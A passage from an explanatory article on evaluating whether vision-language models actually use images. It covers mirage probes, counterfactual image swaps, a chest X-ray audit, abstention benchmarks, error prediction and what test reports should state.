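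The study also argues that answers would rarely match at all seven levels by coincidence, because random guesses between two answers would match the original every time in only 1 case in 128. But a model that defaults to "no" doesn't guess independently at each level, so the unchanged answers on this benchmark are weak evidence that the model ignored the original picture.

### Two possible kinds of mirage

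A model that answers without an image might be using clues in the text, or it might be computing as if it had an image. *Mirage Probes* calls the first "textual biases" and the second "spurious images", and looks for signs of both in Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B (both 2025).

The study ran each question with and without its image. It labeled a response as mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model declined to answer without the image. GPT-4o-mini reworded the questions, which produced pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. Linear probes on the model's main internal vectors, taken from the runs with the image, identified the label 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. A classifier that used only words was right 45% to 67% of the time.

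Probes that used the difference between the two runs did much better, at 71% to 97%. But the label depends on whether the model declined in the run without the image, so these probes may partly detect the refusal. The label is also only a proxy for ignoring the image.

The evidence for two mechanisms comes from differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. The study also measured how much the question text helps the model, using

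Prior Harnessing Index = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis2.5-2B, the index averaged −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA. The negative average means that the VQA-RAD questions made the correct answer less likely, which suggests that the model wasn't getting it from the text. GPT-5 mini also classified the question as needing the image in 98% of the mirage-like cases on VQA-RAD, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. However, it did the same for 99% of the other VQA-RAD cases, so the high rate reflects the benchmark more than the mirages.

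Separating questions that need the image from those that don't did not make the probes more accurate. This counts against the explanation that mixing the two mechanisms lowered their accuracy. The study attributes the result to people and models needing the image for different questions. It presents the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and leaves interventions to future work. If the hypothesis is right, removing guessable questions from a benchmark would reduce only the mirages that come from the text.

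### How far the results carry over to closed models

None of these experiments covers the inside of a closed model, because providers don't give outsiders the necessary access. The general patterns may carry over to closed models, since Salazar and colleagues repeated their main findings in three model families and in Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The details are less likely to carry over because they varied even among the models tested. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance*, the strong link between the probes and the output began 59% to 77% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. Current commercial models may also differ from the models tested in size, training and how they process images.

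A tester can imitate a state swap from outside the model if the provider lets users supply the start of an answer. The tester takes the opening of a description written for image A, attaches image B instead, and lets the model continue. If the opening hasn't mentioned the number of cups, the continuation should give B's number. If the opening states A's number, the continuation shows whether the model corrects it or builds on it. The model computes all its vectors from image B, so this test can't identify the route the information takes, but it can show whether the earlier text or the image has more influence on the continuation.

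## Judging whether a description is grounded

A claim can pass one of the earlier tests without being grounded. It may be true only because the prompt revealed the answer, or it may depend on the image but be false because the model misread it. Combining the tests rules out most of these cases.

### Five questions about one claim

1. Is the claim true of the image? People who haven't seen the prompt should decide.
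2. Does it appear under a neutral prompt?
3. Does it change with a counterfactual image? For a true claim, the tester edits the image to make the claim false. For a false claim, the tester changes the detail that the model may have misread.
4. Does it survive when the tester removes the image?
5. Does a false hint overturn it?

Questions 3 and 4 use the prompt that produced the claim. Their answers are rates over repeated runs, so the tester should decide in advance how to interpret them. For example, a rate might count as changed if it moves by at least 20 percentage points and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

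| True? | Neutral prompt | Counterfactual image | No image | False hint | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Appears | Claim changes | Either | Claim stays | Grounded |
| Yes | Appears | Claim changes | Either | Claim gives way | Grounded, but not robust to hints |
| Either | Rare | Either | Common | Already in the prompt | Prompt-driven |
| Either | Appears | Claim stays | Common | Either | Prior-driven |
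| No | Appears | Claim changes | Rare | Either | Misperceived |
| Either | Appears | Claim stays | Rare | Either | Undecided: other parts of the image may support it |
| Yes | Appears | None available | Common | Either | Undecided: prior and image agree |

The counterfactual image is the most important test of whether a claim is grounded. A claim can be grounded even if the model also makes it when the image is removed, as with the red stop sign. Removing the image is more useful when the counterfactual image doesn't change the claim. If the model also makes the claim often without any image, a prior is probably responsible.

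An error labeled "misperceived" may come from the vision encoder or from the language model misusing a correct signal. With open-weight models, a tester can check whether the right detail was available to the language model, as Li and colleagues did by redrawing pictures from the image tokens.

### The cup picture from start to finish

Image A shows two cups on a wooden table, and image B shows three on the same table. The tester checks three claims about image A. "Two cups" comes from a neutral description, and "three cups" comes from the response to the prompt "Describe the three cups in this image." For "on a table", the tester asks "What are the cups standing on?" so that the model has to give an answer. All the rates are invented, and the rates for "three cups" are the same as in earlier sections.

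| | "Two cups" | "Three cups" | "On a table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True of image A? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Image A, neutral prompt | 94% | 4% | 98% |
| Image A, leading prompt | 36% | 60% | Not tested |
| Image B, prompt that produced the claim | 5% | 98% | 98%, but B has a table too |
| No image, prompt that produced the claim | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| Verdict | Grounded, but not robust to hints | Prompt-driven | Undecided |

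Under the neutral prompt, the model almost never produces "two cups" when the image shows three, so that description is grounded. Its frequency falls to 36% under the leading prompt, so it can't be called grounded for prompts that mention a different number. "Three cups" is rare unless the prompt mentions it, and then it is even more common with no image than with image A.

The tester can't yet tell whether "on a table" is grounded, because the prior and the image both point to the same answer. To find out, the tester needs a photograph of the same cups on grass. The original claim was grounded if the answer changes to "grass", and prior-driven if the model still answers "a table". Blurring the table wouldn't settle the question, since a table would still be a sensible guess.

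The 4% of neutral descriptions that mention three cups also need an explanation. If there is a sugar bowl near the cups, the tester can remove it and see whether the error disappears. But an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to zero requires about 190 runs per picture, so 50 runs probably wouldn't settle this either.

### An output, a model and a benchmark

Judging a single description requires repeated runs with the same image and prompt, and even then the result is a probability. Suppose a tester has one description of image A, written under the leading prompt, that mentions three cups. Three cups appear in 60% of the descriptions written under that prompt and 4% of those written under the neutral one. If these rates are accurate, the prompt made the difference in at least 93% of the leading-prompt descriptions that mention three cups (56/60). The tester can't tell whether this description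 is one of the other 7%.

To judge a model as a whole, the tester needs many images, several prompts and an uncertainty interval that accounts for images outside the test. The result applies only to the model version, type of claim and settings tested. A model that usually follows the image can still base an individual claim on its priors.

Judging a benchmark means deciding whether a good score requires the images. The evidence is the score a text-only model gets and the score from giving the same answer to every question. A benchmark can fail this test even if the models evaluated on it use the images.

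### An audit of chest X-ray models

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, a 2026 audit, covers eight open-weight systems. Five are VLMs: Gemma-4-26B, Mistral-Small-4-119B and MedGemma-1.5-4B (all 2026), Qwen3-VL-32B (2025), and the older LLaVA-Med-7B. Two text-only controls received the questions without the X-rays. The eighth system, a vision-only reference, is a simple classifier on top of an image encoder and received only the X-rays.

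Of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions, 1,852 asked whether a finding such as pneumonia was present. The other 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray. For each question about a finding, the researchers kept the wording and swapped in another patient's X-ray. In a same-label swap, the correct answer stayed the same, and in an opposite-label swap it reversed. They then calculated

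swap specificity premium = answers changed by opposite-label swaps − answers changed by same-label swaps,

using only questions that the system had originally answered correctly. A system that always gives the same answer scores zero.

The audit classified a system as using the image if the premium's 95% interval was above zero, and as ignoring the image if neither swap changed any answers. It classified any other system as unstable. The researchers set this rule before they ran the opposite-label swaps.

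| System | Accuracy, all questions | Changed by same-label swap | Changed by opposite-label swap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | Ignores the image |
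| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | Ignores the image |
| Vision-only reference | 72.2% (findings only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | Uses the image |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. When the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, the systems that used the image still repeated about half of their correct answers, even though the new label made those answers wrong. Errors in the labels may explain some of this, since software extracted them from written reports. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases matched the labels only 82% and 86% of the time.

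A swap also changes everything else about the patient, including medical devices and other diseases. A changed answer therefore shows that the image had an effect, but not that the model detected the finding. Restricting the comparison to X-rays taken from the same direction left all the verdicts unchanged.

For these questions, ordinary scoring by balanced accuracy gives much of the same information as the swaps. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions. A model that sees only the text can't do much better than 50% on the findings, because the same question comes with X-rays that show the finding and X-rays that don't. The four systems that used the image scored 62% to 69%. The swaps are more useful on unbalanced benchmarks, and also show when a system's answers change without following the label, as Mistral's did.

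#### What the benchmark rewards

The text-only MedGemma outscored two of the VLMs overall. It answered "yes" to nearly every question about a finding, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present and "yes" was always correct. On the 1,976 questions that need the image, the best VLM beat the text-only MedGemma by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy.

Replacing the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat was less informative. The three VLMs that used the image answered "no" whenever they gave an answer about a finding, so their accuracy matched the share of questions whose correct answer was "no". Gemma also often declined to answer, noting that the cat picture showed no chest.

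#### Covering the evidence

The researchers also covered the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, then covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually in the mirror position on the other side of the chest.

| System | Changed, marked region covered | Changed, other region covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
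| Vision-only reference | 6.3% | 2.8% |

The vision-only reference used the image most accurately but changed the fewest answers when part of the image was covered, so a low rate of changed answers doesn't show that a system ignores the image. Evidence often remains outside the covering box. Two radiologists checked 120 of the boxes, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did. When radiologists read the covered X-rays, one changed 38% of the answers that had been correct and the other changed 13%.

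#### Comparison with radiologists, and limits

On the balanced set of 200 cases, the systems scored 50% to 73%, below both radiologists. Covering the marked region changed 21% to 28% of the correct answers from the three VLMs that used the image, which is between the two radiologists' rates. These models' answers therefore depended on the marked region about as often as the radiologists' did, but were less accurate. On a separate set of 80 cases where the finding was always present, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "yes", while the three radiologists scored 59% to 81%.

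All the verdicts stayed the same on 1,380 questions about X-rays from a second hospital. But the researchers ran the swaps with only one wording of the question, and the MedGemma models had trained on X-rays from the main collection. The audit also didn't test written reports, which are the main clinical use of these systems. It included no closed models, although the swaps would work on them because they need only a system's answers.

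### Comparing answers before release

A running system can repeat each request without the image and compare the two answers before the user sees either. *MARCUS* is a system for heart tests from AshleyLab, the group behind the mirage study. It has three specialist models, for electrocardiograms, ultrasound and MRI, each built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025). A coordinating program sends each question to the right specialist and combines the results.

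According to Asadi and colleagues, the coordinator also compares each specialist's answer with its answers to reworded questions, to counterfactuals, and to the same question without the image. The specialists often describe images they weren't given when tested alone, but this check reduced the whole system's mirage rate to zero while preserving its diagnostic accuracy. The system could still misread the images it receives, because the mirage rate measures only how often it describes missing ones.

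A rule that withholds every answer that stays the same without the image would be too strict. In the chest X-ray audit, it would have withheld 64% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers to finding questions, because the model gave the same answers without an image. It would have withheld none of Gemma-4-26B's answers to these questions, right or wrong, because Gemma declined to answer every finding question when the image was missing.

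It makes more sense to treat a match between the descriptions produced with and without the image as a reason to check further. The system can compare the two descriptions claim by claim and ask a neutral question about each claim that appears in both. If a claim comes from the user's prompt, the description can attribute it to the user. The extra runs take time and money, so a system might check only the claims that could cause harm, such as a medication dose.

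### Declining when the evidence isn't visible

*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a photograph supports a claim. Each of the 100 sets of test items starts with a photograph and a question such as "Is the laundry basket visible in this photo?" A second photograph of the same scene has one physical change, such as moving the basket into view, and a second question reverses the claim. The models could answer true or false, or decline to answer, and they also stated their confidence.

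The last column of the table shows how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The maximum score is 1. A score of 0 means that confidence didn't help tell them apart, and a negative score means that less confident answers were more often right.

| Model | Declined, of 300 | Accuracy when answering | Confidence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 78 | 85.1% | 0.24 |
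| GPT-4o (2024) | 16 | 83.1% | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 14 | 80.4% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 18 | 79.4% | −0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 18 | 68.4% | 0.37 |

GPT-5 was more cautious than GPT-4o, giving about 15 fewer wrong answers but also about 47 fewer right ones. That trade-off could be worthwhile for reading a medicine label but not for captioning holiday photographs.

All 300 scored items had a definite answer by design. The results therefore show how often models decline when they could answer, but not whether they decline when a photograph doesn't settle the question. A deployment test needs both answerable and unanswerable items.

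The models also had to give a reason when they declined, such as a blocked view or an object out of frame. Tripathi points out that different reasons call for different remedies. For a blind user, "the label is too far away to read" is more useful than a refusal, and the model can include it and still describe everything else.

### Predicting errors from sensitivity or confidence

Zhang tested whether the Visual Sensitivity Index, which measures how much blurring the image changes the next-token distribution, can predict wrong answers. Zhang scored the index by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower index than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

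The index worked best for Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) on two categories of MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark. With the whole image blurred, its AUROC was 0.85 for math and 0.87 for science and technology. These scores probably overstate how well the index would do on new questions, because they are the best of 36 combinations of model and category and come from only 34 and 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023), the AUROC for math was 0.29, which means that wrong answers tended to depend on the image more than right ones.

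On perception benchmarks, the index usually scored between 0.45 and 0.60. The next table compares it with plain confidence, which is the probability of the model's most likely answer.

| Model and benchmark | Confidence | Index, region blurred | Index, whole image blurred | Both blurs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (2024), POPE | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025), POPE | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
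| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), POPE | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), MMVP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Plain confidence was the best predictor in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and perception benchmark. A mixture that included the index was best in seven, and the index alone in one. Zhang chose the best predictor for each combination after seeing the results, and several candidates were mixtures that included the index, so the index had more chances to be part of the best predictor. Developers should start with plain confidence and add the index only if it improves predictions on their own labeled examples.

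High confidence doesn't show that an answer is grounded. In the chest X-ray audit, Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence was 82% for correct answers that changed when the marked region was covered and 94% for those that stayed the same. Some difference like this is expected, because a small change to the image can more easily change an uncertain answer.

### What a report of the test should state

Small choices can change the results. When the chest X-ray researchers dropped the instruction to answer in one word, LLaVA-Med-7B gave usable answers to only 1.5% of the questions. Counting refusals and other non-answers as errors lowered the text-only MedGemma's accuracy from 55.3% to 49.8%. At a minimum, a report should state:

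- the model version, the dates of the runs, how the tester accessed the model, and the temperature and reasoning settings
- the full text of every prompt, including any system prompt, and whether the model could decline
- the number, source and size of the images, and how people checked the labels and edits
- the number of runs per condition, the noise floor, and an interval that covers other images
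- the scoring method, including how often any judge model was wrong under each prompt
- the results for each type of claim with the original, counterfactual and missing image, and with the false hint
- the number of refusals, empty outputs and unreadable outputs in each condition
- for a benchmark, the scores of a text-only model and of a constant answer
- whether the verdict applies to one output, a model or a benchmark, and which claims remain undecided
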